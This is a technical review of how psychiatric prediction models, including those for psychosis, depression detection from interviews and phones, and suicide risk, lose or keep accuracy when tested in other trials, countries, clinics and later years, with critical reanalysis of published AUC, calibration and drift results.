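One example is a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which had an AUC of 0.79 in development. In an external sample that was hard to tell from the original (membership AUC 0.56), the model's AUC was 0.76. A sample from hospital care was easier to tell apart (membership AUC 0.68) and had a wider spread of risk, and the model's AUC rose to 0.85. Judged by AUC alone, the model would seem to work better in the hospital sample, but its predicted risks there were too low, with actual odds almost twice as high as predicted.

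Psychiatric researchers have begun to compare the case mix of development and validation populations. *Transdiagnostic individualized clinically-based risk calculator for the automatic detection of individuals at-risk*, which tested a psychosis model in 2,430,333 US patients, set out to do this first. The comparison matters because most external validation studies use whatever data are convenient, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*.

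De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, weight the patients in each sample so that the samples resemble one target population. The AUCs then refer to the same case mix. This works only where the populations overlap, because weighting cannot add severely ill patients to a sample that has none.

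### Locating the patients behind a gap

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a serious failure in a small group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. The entire two-point drop could come from patients with one disease.

Their method, SHIFT, starts from a division much like the one for the AUC. Let $r_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the model's average error for patients with characteristics $x$ in the old population, and $r_{\text{new}}(x)$ the same in the new one. With $M_{\text{old}}$ and $M_{\text{new}}$ for averages over the old and new patients, the change in error is

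$$\big(M_{\text{new}}[r_{\text{old}}] - M_{\text{old}}[r_{\text{old}}]\big) + M_{\text{new}}[r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}].$$

The difference in round brackets is the effect of covariate shift, and the last term is the effect of concept shift.

This works for any error that can be measured for each patient separately, such as a wrong classification. The AUC can't be measured that way because it compares patients in pairs.

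The user chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss of performance that would matter. For each type of shift, SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup of at least that size has lost more than that amount. If one has, it runs a second round of tests to look for a few variables that could explain the loss. A variable remains a candidate unless the data rule it out, so a small sample tends to leave many candidates. Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to work out which candidates are the real cause.

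In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) score how similar each new patient is to the development patients. They train an autoencoder on part of the development data. This neural network compresses a patient's data and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs the data less accurately when a patient is unlike those it was trained on, so the reconstruction error measures how unusual the patient is. A hospital can run the trained network on its own patients without seeing the development patients' records.

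Azizmalayeri and colleagues then test the model separately on patients who are similar to those in the development data and on patients who are not. In data on deaths after heart-valve replacement, some poor overall results included subgroups in which the model did as well as in internal validation, and some acceptable overall results included subgroups in which it did badly. If performance is still poor after matching new patients to the development data, they suspect overfitting or concept shift, but their comparison can't distinguish between the two.

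None of these methods can account for a variable that nobody recorded. Zhang and colleagues list medication adherence and recent life events among the variables missing from their bipolar data. Two clinics whose patients have identical records could therefore have different average risks. For example, if the risk of a suicide attempt at both clinics is 2% for patients who take their medication and 10% for those who have stopped, the average risk is 2.8% at a clinic where one patient in ten has stopped and 5.2% at a clinic where four in ten have.

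A similarity score would rate the two groups as equally close to the development patients. The benchmark and SHIFT would both attribute the difference to a changed relation between predictors and outcome, although stopping medication is equally dangerous at both clinics. Refitting the model at the second clinic would correct the average risk, but the model would still give the same prediction to a patient who had stopped medication and one who hadn't.

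## Tests in other trials, clinics and countries

A prediction model developed in one clinical trial has a good chance of working in another, because diagnosis, symptom ratings and treatment vary much less between trials than between ordinary clinics.

### Antipsychotic response in five trials

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia from a Yale University archive. The trials ran at 194 sites in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and 1,513 patients had symptom ratings at the start and after four weeks. One trial was of adults in a first episode, two were of adults with chronic schizophrenia, one was of older adults and one was of teenagers.

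The models predicted remission at four weeks, meaning that a patient's core symptoms were mild or absent. They used 217 predictors, covering demographics, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood tests and whether the patient received an antipsychotic or a placebo. Some were interaction terms, which let a predictor have a different weight in patients on placebo. Chekroud and colleagues used an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights and can drop predictors. They registered their design before they had access to the data.

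| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within the trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Built in one trial, tested in another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Built in four trials, tested in the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 happened inside the trials. The drop from 0.72 to 0.60 in cross-validation is optimism, and the remaining 0.06 is the difference in score between patients in the same trial and patients in another one. The loss between trials looks more serious when measured from chance, because the margin over chance fell from 0.10 in cross-validation to 0.04 in other trials.

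Some of that 0.06 drop may have causes other than poorer discrimination. Chekroud and colleagues compared 400 settings of the elastic net by cross-validation and reported the best score, so 0.60 is probably slightly too high. Remission rates also differed (47% in the first-episode trial and 24% in older adults), so a model built on the first group will predict too many remissions in the second. Its balanced accuracy can then fall at the same threshold, even if it ranks patients as well as before.

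Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons why the models didn't carry over:

- *The patients may be too different.* Schizophrenia is a broad diagnosis that covers very different stages of illness. But the researchers found little sign of transfer even between the most similar trials. The three pairs that beat chance all came from the three trials of adults who were not selected for old age, and the pattern did not hold consistently under other definitions of response.
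- *The trials may not have recorded what matters.* They had no psychosocial information, for example, which has predicted outcomes in first-episode psychosis. More patients might also help, although pooling four trials raised the number available for training from at most 481 to at least 1,032 and made no difference.
- *Outcomes may depend on the context.* Recruitment, entry criteria and treatment protocols are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model built on one trial can't learn their effects.

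Five trials from one drug company give only limited support for a general conclusion. The 20 pairs are also not independent tests, because each trial appears in eight of them. Only 24 of the 99 older adults remitted, so a model would need a balanced accuracy above about 0.61 in that trial to be clearly better than chance.

Differences between the drugs seem less important. The researchers converted all doses to a common scale, though they concede that antipsychotics may differ in ways that affect prediction. The four-week outcome is a bigger limitation because the full remission criteria require symptoms to stay mild for six months.

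The best objection is that the models had so little predictive signal to begin with. Two of the five were indistinguishable from chance in cross-validation, so they had almost no accuracy to lose in another trial. The study is stronger evidence that these 217 predictors barely predict four-week remission than that good models fail in new trials.

In other trials, the models averaged 54%, and the best reached 61%. PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) made this result sound worse than it was by reporting that the models "failed to break 50%". In the same article, Chekroud compares small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, which clinicians know not to get excited about. Joshua Gordon, who was then leaving his post as director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggests adding computer tasks that measure how well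 a patient's brain performs particular functions.

### A later test with two trials

Two of Chekroud's co-authors, Alkomiet Hasan and Nikolaos Koutsouleris, also worked on a later study that had more success. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, used data from a trial of 594 people with established schizophrenia and a European trial of 323 people in a first episode of psychosis. They built models on each trial using 91 baseline variables, including two cognitive tests, and tested them on the other trial. The models predicted outcomes three months after treatment began.

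The remission model developed in the established group had a balanced accuracy of 0.69 in that group and 0.635 in first-episode patients. The model developed in first-episode patients scored 0.624 in that group and 0.657 in the established group. Models that predicted a patient's total symptom score also worked when applied to the other group.

Models that predicted improvement did much worse. The correlation between predicted and actual percentage change in symptoms was only 0.15 to 0.23 in the trial used to develop the models and 0.14 to 0.20 in the other trial. Models that predicted a 25% reduction in symptoms, a common definition of response, were weak in the development trial and failed in the other.

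A likely reason is that a patient's symptoms at the start are a good predictor of symptoms three months later. Someone who begins with mild symptoms is already close to remission, whatever the drug does. Coutts and colleagues checked this by comparing patients whose symptoms changed with those whose symptoms didn't. In the established group, the correlation for total symptoms was 0.65 among patients whose symptoms changed little, 0.42 among those who improved by 20% and 0.13 among those who got 20% worse.

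They argue that the remission model uses more than baseline severity, because it worked best in the middle of the severity range, where baseline severity alone should help least. That is a fair point, but the model's balanced accuracy in that range was only 0.60 to 0.62, compared with 0.69 over the whole range, so differences in baseline severity must account for a good part of the overall result.

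This may also explain why predictions of remission transferred here but not in the five Yale trials. Baseline symptom scores had standard deviations of 18 and 20 in the two later trials but only 9 to 14 in the Yale ones. If baseline severity alone gives an AUC of 0.70 where the standard deviation is 18, the same relation gives 0.64 where it is 12, by the formula $\Phi(bs/\sqrt{2})$. The two studies also differ in follow-up time, use of placebo and cognitive tests, so the comparison can't establish the cause. A timed test of matching symbols to digits was among the important predictors in both remission models, which gives Gordon's suggestion some support.

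The predicted probabilities transferred less well than the ranking of patients. Only 30.5% of the established group were in remission at three months, compared with 67.8% of first-episode patients. As expected, the model developed on the established group overestimated the risk of non-remission in the first-episode trial. Its average calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.23, and Coutts and colleagues consider 0.1 or less good.

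### Depression interviews in other languages and settings

Scores have fallen much more for interview models. Ishikawa and Duke, who also ranked 96 models on E-DAIC, rebuilt a published model for CMDC, a set of 78 Chinese interviews. The model turns each answer into numbers with a Chinese language model, estimates the probability of depression from each answer by logistic regression, and averages these probabilities for each person. Its AUC was 0.98 in cross-validation that kept each person's answers together.

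They then applied the model, unchanged, to two other Chinese data sets, MODMA and PDCH. The AUC was 0.672 on the 36 people in MODMA. PDCH contains 62 clinical consultations, with severity rated on the Hamilton scale. The result on PDCH depends on who is counted as depressed.

| PDCH cut-off | AUC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 0.564 | 0.127 |
| 17 or more | 0.442 | 0.361 |
| 24 or more | 0.422 | 0.446 |

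The AUC falls as the cut-off rises, while macro-F1 more than triples. A rule that called all 62 PDCH patients not depressed would get exactly these three macro-F1 scores if 53, 27 and 12 of them reached the three cut-offs. So the model almost certainly labelled everyone in PDCH not depressed, and its macro-F1 rose only because that label was right for more people at the stricter cut-offs. On the English interviews in E-DAIC, the model seems to have labelled all 275 people depressed. Its macro-F1 there was 0.238, the score it would get by doing so.

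A clinic could fix labels this bad by using data from a few local patients to choose a new threshold, but changing the threshold wouldn't raise an AUC of 0.564.

The three AUCs on PDCH are very imprecise. With 53 patients above the lowest cut-off and 9 below it, the standard error is about 0.10, so the decline from 0.564 to 0.422 could easily be chance. The fall from 0.98 to 0.672 on MODMA is too large to be chance. Case mix probably contributes to the poor result on PDCH, since nearly all its patients have at least some symptoms.

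Ishikawa and Duke ran the same kind of test on an Italian model that combines sound and text. On its original data, the model's macro-F1 was 0.955. On other data sets, the combined model's AUC ranged from 0.425 to 0.630. The text part relies on an Italian language model, so its failure on Chinese and English is unsurprising. The sound-only part had an AUC of 0.768 on the Chinese CMDC interviews, better than one might expect across two unrelated languages, but was close to chance on MODMA (0.482) and E-DAIC (0.518).

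One reason text models may not work as well in new settings is that their scores rise when people talk explicitly about symptoms. Ishikawa and Duke had a language model mark the parts of each E-DAIC interview in which the person spoke a lot about depressive symptoms and the parts in which they spoke little about them, then scored both parts for the same person. A text model's predicted probability of depression was 0.42 higher, on average, in the symptom-heavy parts, while an audio model's hardly changed (−0.004).

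The person is equally depressed in both parts of the interview, so the text score depends heavily on the topic. What patients say about sleep, mood and suicide is good clinical evidence, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But an interview that asks about symptoms directly will produce more symptom talk than one that doesn't, and a model trained on one kind may misjudge everyone in the other. Ishikawa and Duke didn't test this on the Chinese model, so it is only a plausible explanation for the failed transfers. The size of the effect also depends on the rubric the language model used to mark the interviews.

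### Phone data with one data set left out

For models that estimate mood from phones and wearables, the measurements also change with the device and the software. A person's recorded sleep or movement can differ between two studies even if they behave the same way in both. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *TimeSRL* that methods with competitive results within one study can score close to a trivial baseline on a new data set.

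Their own system is designed to avoid this by having a language model turn several days of numerical phone data into a written description of the person's behaviour, such as a disrupted routine or a gradual withdrawal. The model then predicts the person's anxiety or depression score from the description alone. No one has written example descriptions to train it on, so the training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate predictions.

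Fan and colleagues trained the system on all but one of the data sets in a benchmark and tested it on the one left out. For anxiety, its average error was 3.1% to 10.1% lower than that of strong conventional methods, and for depression it was 3.2% to 9.6% lower. The improvement over other uses of language models was larger, up to 57.6% for depression.

These percentages show that the system predicts better than the conventional methods on new groups of people, but not that it predicts well. If the conventional methods are close to a trivial baseline, a system with 3% to 10% less error may still be close to it. Fan and colleagues also trained the system on one benchmark and tested it on another with different sensing software, and report that it did nearly as well as it had within a benchmark. That is encouraging, but the results within a benchmark also came from tests on a left-out data set,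 so they already included any loss from moving to a new data set.

### Suicide models in a navy, a second country and a new kind of visit

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee uses a random forest to predict suicide attempts within 30 days of a visit. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues tested the model there in real time on 77,973 patients (*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, 2021). They advised recalibrating it before using it in any new setting.

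Ripperger, Kolli and colleagues (2023), in *External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian-Based Suicide Risk Model*, applied the model to 6.5 million visits by 260,583 active-duty personnel at a US Navy medical centre and its clinics in Virginia. Suicidal behaviour followed 0.26% of the visits within 30 days. The model's AUC was 0.836 across Vanderbilt and 0.73 across all the Navy visits. At the branch clinics, which provide routine care, it was 0.77, the figure in the study's abstract. The AUC at individual branch clinics ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, but both extremes come from clinics where no more than 20 people had a recorded event.

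Case mix alone might explain the loss of 0.07 to 0.11 in AUC. Vanderbilt sees patients of all ages with every kind of illness. Navy personnel have to be fit for service, and 40% of those in the study were aged 20 to 24. Age was the most important predictor in the Vanderbilt model, but it can't separate people who are about the same age. Ripperger and colleagues didn't calculate the AUC to expect from the Navy's case mix, so this explanation is untested.

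Calibration was very poor. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (1 for an event, 0 for none), was 0.10. Predicting the average risk for every visit would have scored 0.0026, so the predictions must have been far too high for many people. The main reason is probably that the Vanderbilt researchers had trained the model on a case-control sample, in which attempts are much more common than in ordinary care.

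In the Navy study, Ripperger and colleagues also retrained the random forest on the clinics' own data and got a cross-validated AUC of 0.92. By that measure, the Navy seemed to need its own model, since the civilian model's AUC was only 0.77. But when they trained the forest on two years of visits and tested it on the next three, its AUC was 0.75, no better than the civilian model's. Average precision, roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all thresholds, fell from 0.62 to 0.003. A drop that large suggests severe overfitting or a leak, even though the researchers kept each person's records together during cross-validation.

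The OxMIS2 models held up even better. In *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026) used Swedish national registers to predict suicide within 12 months of an episode of specialist care. They built one logistic regression for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, from 48,373 people and 422 suicides, and one for bipolar disorder, from 61,684 people and 357 suicides. The models have 11 and 9 predictors respectively, such as sex, earlier self-harm and a recent psychiatric admission. The researchers picked one random episode per person, which avoids the problem of repeated visits.

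They then applied both models, with every weight fixed, to people with the same diagnoses in Finland.

| Model | Sweden, apparent AUC | Sweden, corrected for optimism | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia-spectrum | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 (0.66–0.71) |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 (0.73–0.80) |

The schizophrenia model scored no lower in Finland than in the country where it was developed, and the bipolar model's drop of 0.03 could be due to chance. But with a score of 0.68, the schizophrenia model ranks patients only moderately well in either country.

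In Finland, the schizophrenia model's predicted odds of suicide were about 18% too high on average, and the bipolar model showed no clear bias. Both models overestimated risk in the few people with predictions above about 3%. Yu and colleagues used Finnish data to correct the schizophrenia model's average prediction and capped all predictions at 5%. The corrected results don't test the original model, but its predictions were already close. Yu and colleagues also note that Finland and Sweden have similar health care, so the models still need testing outside the Nordic countries.

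A change in the kind of visit can affect a model's score as much as a change of country. *Validation of a Multivariable Model to Predict Suicide Attempt* (2024) tested a model designed for any outpatient mental health visit on first appointments, where the clinic may know little about the patient. The data covered 1.6 million scheduled appointments at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, and a suicide attempt followed 2,800 of them within 90 days. The AUC was 0.77 (0.76–0.78). Models of the same outcome after ordinary mental health visits have reached about 0.85 on later patients, so this model probably lost some accuracy on first appointments, although those were different models in other health systems. The 10% of appointments with the highest predicted risk included 48.8% of those followed by an attempt.

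A calibration error for a rare outcome means little unless the reader compares it with how often the outcome occurs. The study reports an error of 0.0012, but only 0.17% of appointments preceded an attempt, so a model that predicted zero risk for everyone would have an error of just 0.0017. The reported error is about 70% of the average risk, compared with about 20% for both OxMIS2 models in Finland before any correction.

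Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, tested a leading suicide-risk model from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of large US health systems, on more than 750,000 patient encounters at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts. They conclude that existing models did not generalise well. Deep learning had higher sensitivity than conventional machine learning but did significantly worse on most other measures.

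### Twenty-two psychosis models in one sample

Most studies test one model, often the researchers' own. In *Towards Clinical Application of Prediction Models for Transition to Psychosis*, Rosen, Betz and colleagues (2021) instead searched the literature for every model that uses clinical or neuropsychological data to predict a first psychotic episode in people at high risk. They found 22 and tested them all on the same 173 people from PRONIA, a mostly European study of early psychosis.

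The 22 models' AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. According to the review *Predictors of transition in patients with clinical high risk for psychosis*, 13 of the models did better than chance and only two reached 0.70. All of them were applied to the same patients, so differences in case mix can't explain why some did better than others in this test.

Clinicians who estimated the same people's risk had an AUC of 0.75, and no model significantly outperformed them. Combining the clinicians' estimates with the best model gave an AUC of 0.84. This may be too high, because Rosen and colleagues identified the best model on the same 173 people. The main PRONIA sample had only 26 transitions to psychosis. If the 173 included about that many, the standard error of an AUC of 0.75 is about 0.06, and the top score among 22 models will be partly luck.

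Some psychosis models have done well elsewhere. *Multimodal Machine Learning Workflows for Prediction of Psychosis* describes models built in PRONIA. The models performed similarly when the researchers left out one site at a time and when they used three independent data sets with 45 further transitions to psychosis. Only the simpler clinical model, the brain-scan model and a combination of the two could be tested in those data sets, which lacked measurements the other models needed.

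A risk calculator from the second North American Prodrome Longitudinal Study also passed an external validation, according to *Prediction and Prevention in the Clinical High-Risk for Psychosis Paradigm*. Its concordance in the development data was 0.71. The researchers had chosen its predictors from earlier literature rather than by searching their own data, which reduces the risk of overfitting.

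### What the models that travel have in common

Reviews confirm that scores usually drop in external validation, but they show less clearly by how much. *Risk Prediction Models for the Onset of Mental Health Disorders* (2026) searched the literature up to October 2025 for externally tested models of onset in people under 30 and paired each model's internal and external validations. It found 14 models, nine of them for psychosis. Most had an AUC above 0.70 in internal validation, but substantially fewer did comparably well in external validation. Counting models above 0.70 doesn't measure the size of the drop, since a fall from 0.71 to 0.69 counts the same as a fall from 0.90 to 0.60. The review also leaves out models that nobody has tested externally.

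For models predicting treatment outcomes in mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders, the pooled external AUC is about 0.76, but a new model's AUC could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.51 and 0.90. With a range that wide, the average is of little use to a clinic considering one particular model. Knowing which features make a model likely to maintain its performance on new patients would be more useful.

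Some models may hold up better on new patients because they were developed with enough patients who had the rarer outcome. The table compares models by the number of these patients per predictor that the researchers considered. The scores on development data are cross-validated or corrected for optimism.

| Model | Patients with the rarer outcome | Candidate predictors | Patients per predictor | Home score | Score elsewhere |
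|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission, five Yale trials | 24–153 | 217 | 0.1–0.7 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Remission, first episode | 104 | 91 | 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Remission, established schizophrenia | 181 | 91 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| OxMIS2, bipolar disorder | 357 | 23 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| OxMIS2, schizophrenia-spectrum | 422 | 23 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The remission scores are balanced accuracy and the OxMIS2 scores are AUCs, so only the changes within a row are comparable. The models with the fewest patients per predictor kept the least of their margin over chance. But the first-episode model scored higher outside its development setting with only 1.1 patients per predictor, so a high ratio isn't essential. Judging by the Mental Health Research Network model's performance at UMass, plenty of data isn't enough either.

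How well a model performs in a new setting probably depends more on what its predictors measure than on how many it has. Earlier self-harm is likely to mean much the same thing in Stockholm and Helsinki, while a pattern in someone's answers depends on which questions were asked. The simple predictors in OxMIS2 may help explain its success, since a short list of well-recorded facts is easier to reproduce in another country. But the Vanderbilt model kept most of its discrimination in the Navy with 1,631 predictors, and among externally tested models of treatment outcome, the number of predictors shows no relation to the AUC.

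Shared coding seems necessary but not sufficient. Yu and colleagues matched every definition between the Swedish and Finnish registers, and Ripperger and colleagues translated the Navy's newer diagnosis codes into the older set that the Vanderbilt model uses. Neither test could have succeeded without that work. But the five Yale trials all used the same symptom scale and collected similar baseline data, and their models still failed.

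Where local recording differs too much for a model to transfer, researchers can use the same method to train a new one at each site. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* describes separate models trained in each of five US health systems. Good results from that design show that the method works in many places, but a hospital would still need enough recorded suicide attempts among its own patients to train a model.

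The choice of outcome may matter most to whether a model transfers. A death by suicide is a definite event that both Nordic countries record almost completely. Remission at three months depends on a rating of the patient's condition at that time, which is closely tied to how ill the patient was at the start. Improvement is the difference between two ratings, so it contains the errors of both, and subtracting the first rating removes much of what made the final one predictable. In the study by Coutts and colleagues, models built from the same patients and the same 91 predictors transferred when predicting remission but not when predicting a 25% reduction in symptoms.

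A clinician choosing a drug wants to know how much the patient will improve on it. A model that mainly identifies patients who are already less ill may predict remission accurately in every trial and still be no help with that choice.

OxMIS2 has nearly every advantage, including many events, few predictors, matched registers and a definite outcome, so it is unclear which of them explain its success. To help separate their effects, researchers could rebuild the models from random subsets of the Swedish data with 50, 100 or 200 suicides and see at what point the Finnish AUC begins to fall.

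## Tests on later patients

A model can become less accurate even at the hospital that built it. Over a few years, the hospital's diagnosis codes, screening rules and patients change, and clinicians who act on the model's predictions change the outcomes too. But some suicide-risk models have ranked patients as well several years later as they did in development.

### What changes from year to year

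In October 2015, US health systems moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10). Under ICD-9, staff marked self-harm by adding a cause-of-injury code to the diagnosis. In the ten health systems covered by *Changes in Coding of Suicide Attempts or Self-Harm*, recorded self-harm rose abruptly at the switch, almost certainly because of the new codes. At Vanderbilt, Walsh and colleagues confirmed more than 90% of coded attempts under ICD-10, compared with 58% in earlier work under ICD-9. So a model trained on data from before the switch and tested on later data is tested on a different outcome, which may be easier to predict.

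The diagnoses that models use as predictors changed less. In *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording*, monthly rates for seven of eight groups of diagnoses were similar in the years before and after the switch to ICD-10-CM. The rate for the eighth, psychosis outside the schizophrenia spectrum, fell from 48 to 33 per 100,000, probably because of how the record software converted old codes into new ones.

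A new screening policy can change what an entry in the record means. If clinicians ask about suicidal thoughts only when a patient worries them, a record that they asked is a warning sign, but it stops being one once they ask everyone. The US Veterans Health Administration introduced this broader kind of screening, called Risk ID, shortly before the pandemic. The pandemic then moved many visits to telephone and video. *Depression and Suicide Risk Screening in the Veterans Health Administration* reports that this shift disrupted suicide screening but not depression screening.

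The pandemic also changed how often people used hospitals. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a general medical score that predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than 5 million veterans a year. From 2016 to 2021 the score's AUC was stable, but among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues point to shifts in service use and to a fall in the outcome rate from 3.76% to 2.97%. The lower outcome rate explains nearly all of the drop, because the outcome rate fell by 21% and the positive predictive value by 22%, and the two fall by about the same proportion when a model flags the same share of people and ranks them as well as before.

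### How fast suicide models age at Mass General Brigham

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, trained models to predict suicide attempts on data from one year and tested them on data from later years. They used records from 2005 on for 412,943 Mass General Brigham patients with a mental health diagnosis. For each patient, they picked one visit at random and predicted whether a coded suicide attempt would follow within a year. The predictors were 103 features from the previous year's diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests, plus age, gender and race. Because each patient had only one visit in the data, no patient could appear in both the training year and a later test year.

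The researchers kept every patient who had an attempt and sampled 20 controls for each. This doesn't distort the AUC, but it sets the rate of attempts in the sample at about 5%. They also report no measure of calibration, so the study can't show whether the predicted risks stayed accurate.

They built models for each year from 2010 to 2020 in five ways:

- *Single-year* models use only that year's patients.
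- *Pooled* models use all patients up to and including that year.
- *TransGLM* fits that year's patients while pulling the weights towards those of similar earlier years.
- *Maximin* combines the yearly models to protect against the worst case among them.
- *ADAPT* is the researchers' own method.

To measure ageing, they compared an older model with a same-year model on the same test patients:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{same year}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{older}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{same year}} - 0.5}$$

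The result is the share of its margin over chance that the older model has lost, averaged over the available test years. Both AUCs are calculated on the same people, so a change in case mix affects both.

For example, on patients from 2020, the pooled model had an AUC of 0.888 when its training data ended in 2019 and 0.824 when they ended in 2015. If we use the 0.888 as the score of a same-year model, although its training data ended a year earlier, the older model lost (0.888 − 0.824)/(0.888 − 0.5) = 0.064/0.388, or 16.5%, of the AUC above 0.5.

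In the table, the same-year columns average over all the years tested, and the 2020 columns average over models trained for earlier years. All the models were trained at Mass General Brigham (MGB), including those tested on patients at Duke University's health system.

| Method | MGB, same year | Duke, same year | MGB, 2020 patients | Duke, 2020 patients | Eight-year loss at MGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
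| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.881 | 0.800 | 7.65% |
| Pooled | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.850 | 0.770 | 18.0% |
| Single-year | 0.763 | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.758 | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.749 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 5.16% |

Maximin's AUC fell least over eight years, but only because it was low to begin with, and it was still the lowest of the five on 2020 patients. ADAPT's AUC fell by 2.57% over two years, about half as much as pooling's (5.14%).

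The eight-year figures come from only three comparisons, because the models cover 2010 to 2020. All three span the switch to ICD-10, so the figures can't separate the effect of gradual ageing from the effect of the switch. The switch may have lowered performance only slightly. On 2020 patients, the version of ADAPT trained for 2016 had an AUC of 0.869, the version trained for 2015 had 0.863, and even the oldest versions had at least 0.862. Xiong and colleagues had grouped the codes into broader diagnoses, which probably helped.

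### How ADAPT works

ADAPT builds a model in three steps:

1. Fit a separate logistic regression to each past year, and another to half of the current year's patients.
2. Form weighted averages of these models, and keep the ones that predict well enough in the other half of the current year's patients. These are the "plausible futures". The cut-off for error is halfway between the error of the current-year model and that of the best mixture of past models.
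3. Find the model that does best in the worst of these futures. With a standard approximation, the answer is the plausible future closest to the current-year model.

In the third step, if the current-year model has a lower error than the best mixture of past models, it meets the cut-off and counts as a plausible future. It is then also the closest one, so ADAPT returns it unchanged. ADAPT therefore makes a difference only when one year has too few patients to train a model that beats the best mixture of past models. This was probably common at Mass General Brigham, because ADAPT beat the single-year models by 0.052 even on same-year patients. Much of its advantage may come from using older data, and less from protecting against future changes.

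ADAPT also assumes that the future will be roughly a mixture of the past and the present, and that the distribution of patient characteristics will stay the same. Xiong and colleagues concede that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures. In their simulations, ADAPT performed best under a sudden change, but they generated the simulated weights largely by mixing earlier ones, which suits the method.

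### Why the AUC rose at Duke

On same-year patients, all five methods had a higher AUC at Duke than at the hospitals that supplied their training data. Xiong and colleagues suggest that data quality differed between Duke and those hospitals. Because the models' weights were fixed, the higher AUC shows that differences in patients or records can outweigh any loss in performance from using a model at a new hospital.

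The years covered may also matter, because the Mass General Brigham average goes back to 2010, Duke's records begin around 2014, and later patients seem to have been easier to rank. For patients from 2020 alone, the AUC was 0.07 to 0.08 lower at Duke than at Mass General Brigham for every method. Such a similar drop across five methods suggests that the patients or their records caused it. The models therefore appear to do better at Duke in the same-year averages but worse there in the 2020 results.

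### Seven health systems, two to eight years on

Ageing was much milder in a larger dataset. In *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data*, Walker, Shortreed and colleagues (2021) retested four logistic regressions that predict a suicide attempt or a suicide within 90 days. Earlier researchers had built the models from visits to seven US health systems between 2009 and mid-2015. The new data covered 10.8 million visits to the same systems between 2014 and 2017.

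| Outcome and type of visit | Development AUC | Later AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt, specialist mental health | 0.851 | 0.862 (0.860–0.864) |
| Attempt, general medical | 0.853 | 0.864 (0.860–0.869) |
| Suicide, specialist mental health | 0.861 | 0.806 (0.790–0.822) |
| Suicide, general medical | 0.833 | 0.804 (0.782–0.829) |

The AUC for attempts rose slightly even though every visit in that test came after the switch to ICD-10. More accurate codes could partly explain the rise. The patients' records had also changed. The share of specialist visits by people with an anxiety diagnosis in the past five years rose from 62% to 80%, and the share by people with a personality disorder diagnosis rose from 6% to 16%.

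For suicide deaths, the drop of 0.055 after specialist visits is probably real, but the drop of 0.029 after general medical visits could be due to chance. The later data contain only 356 deaths in total. Even if all of them had followed specialist visits, the Hanley–McNeil formula would give an interval of about 0.03 on either side of the estimate, nearly twice as wide as the published one.

Walker and colleagues suggest that the models of death were more prone to overfitting because deaths are rare. Overfitting alone wouldn't explain a gap, since the development AUC also came from held-out visits, where an overfitted model should also do badly. But the original researchers had split the data by visit, not by person, so one person's visits could fall on both sides of the split, which could have raised the development AUC. Another possible cause is the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which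 supplies about a third of the predictors in these models. The share of visits with an answer to its question about suicidal thoughts more than doubled between the two periods.

Calibration was good for most patients but poor for those with the very highest scores. In the top 0.5% of specialist visits by score, the average predicted risk of an attempt was 17.4%, while the observed rate was 12.0%. For death after general medical visits, the top group's predicted risk was 0.50%, almost four times the observed rate of 0.13%.

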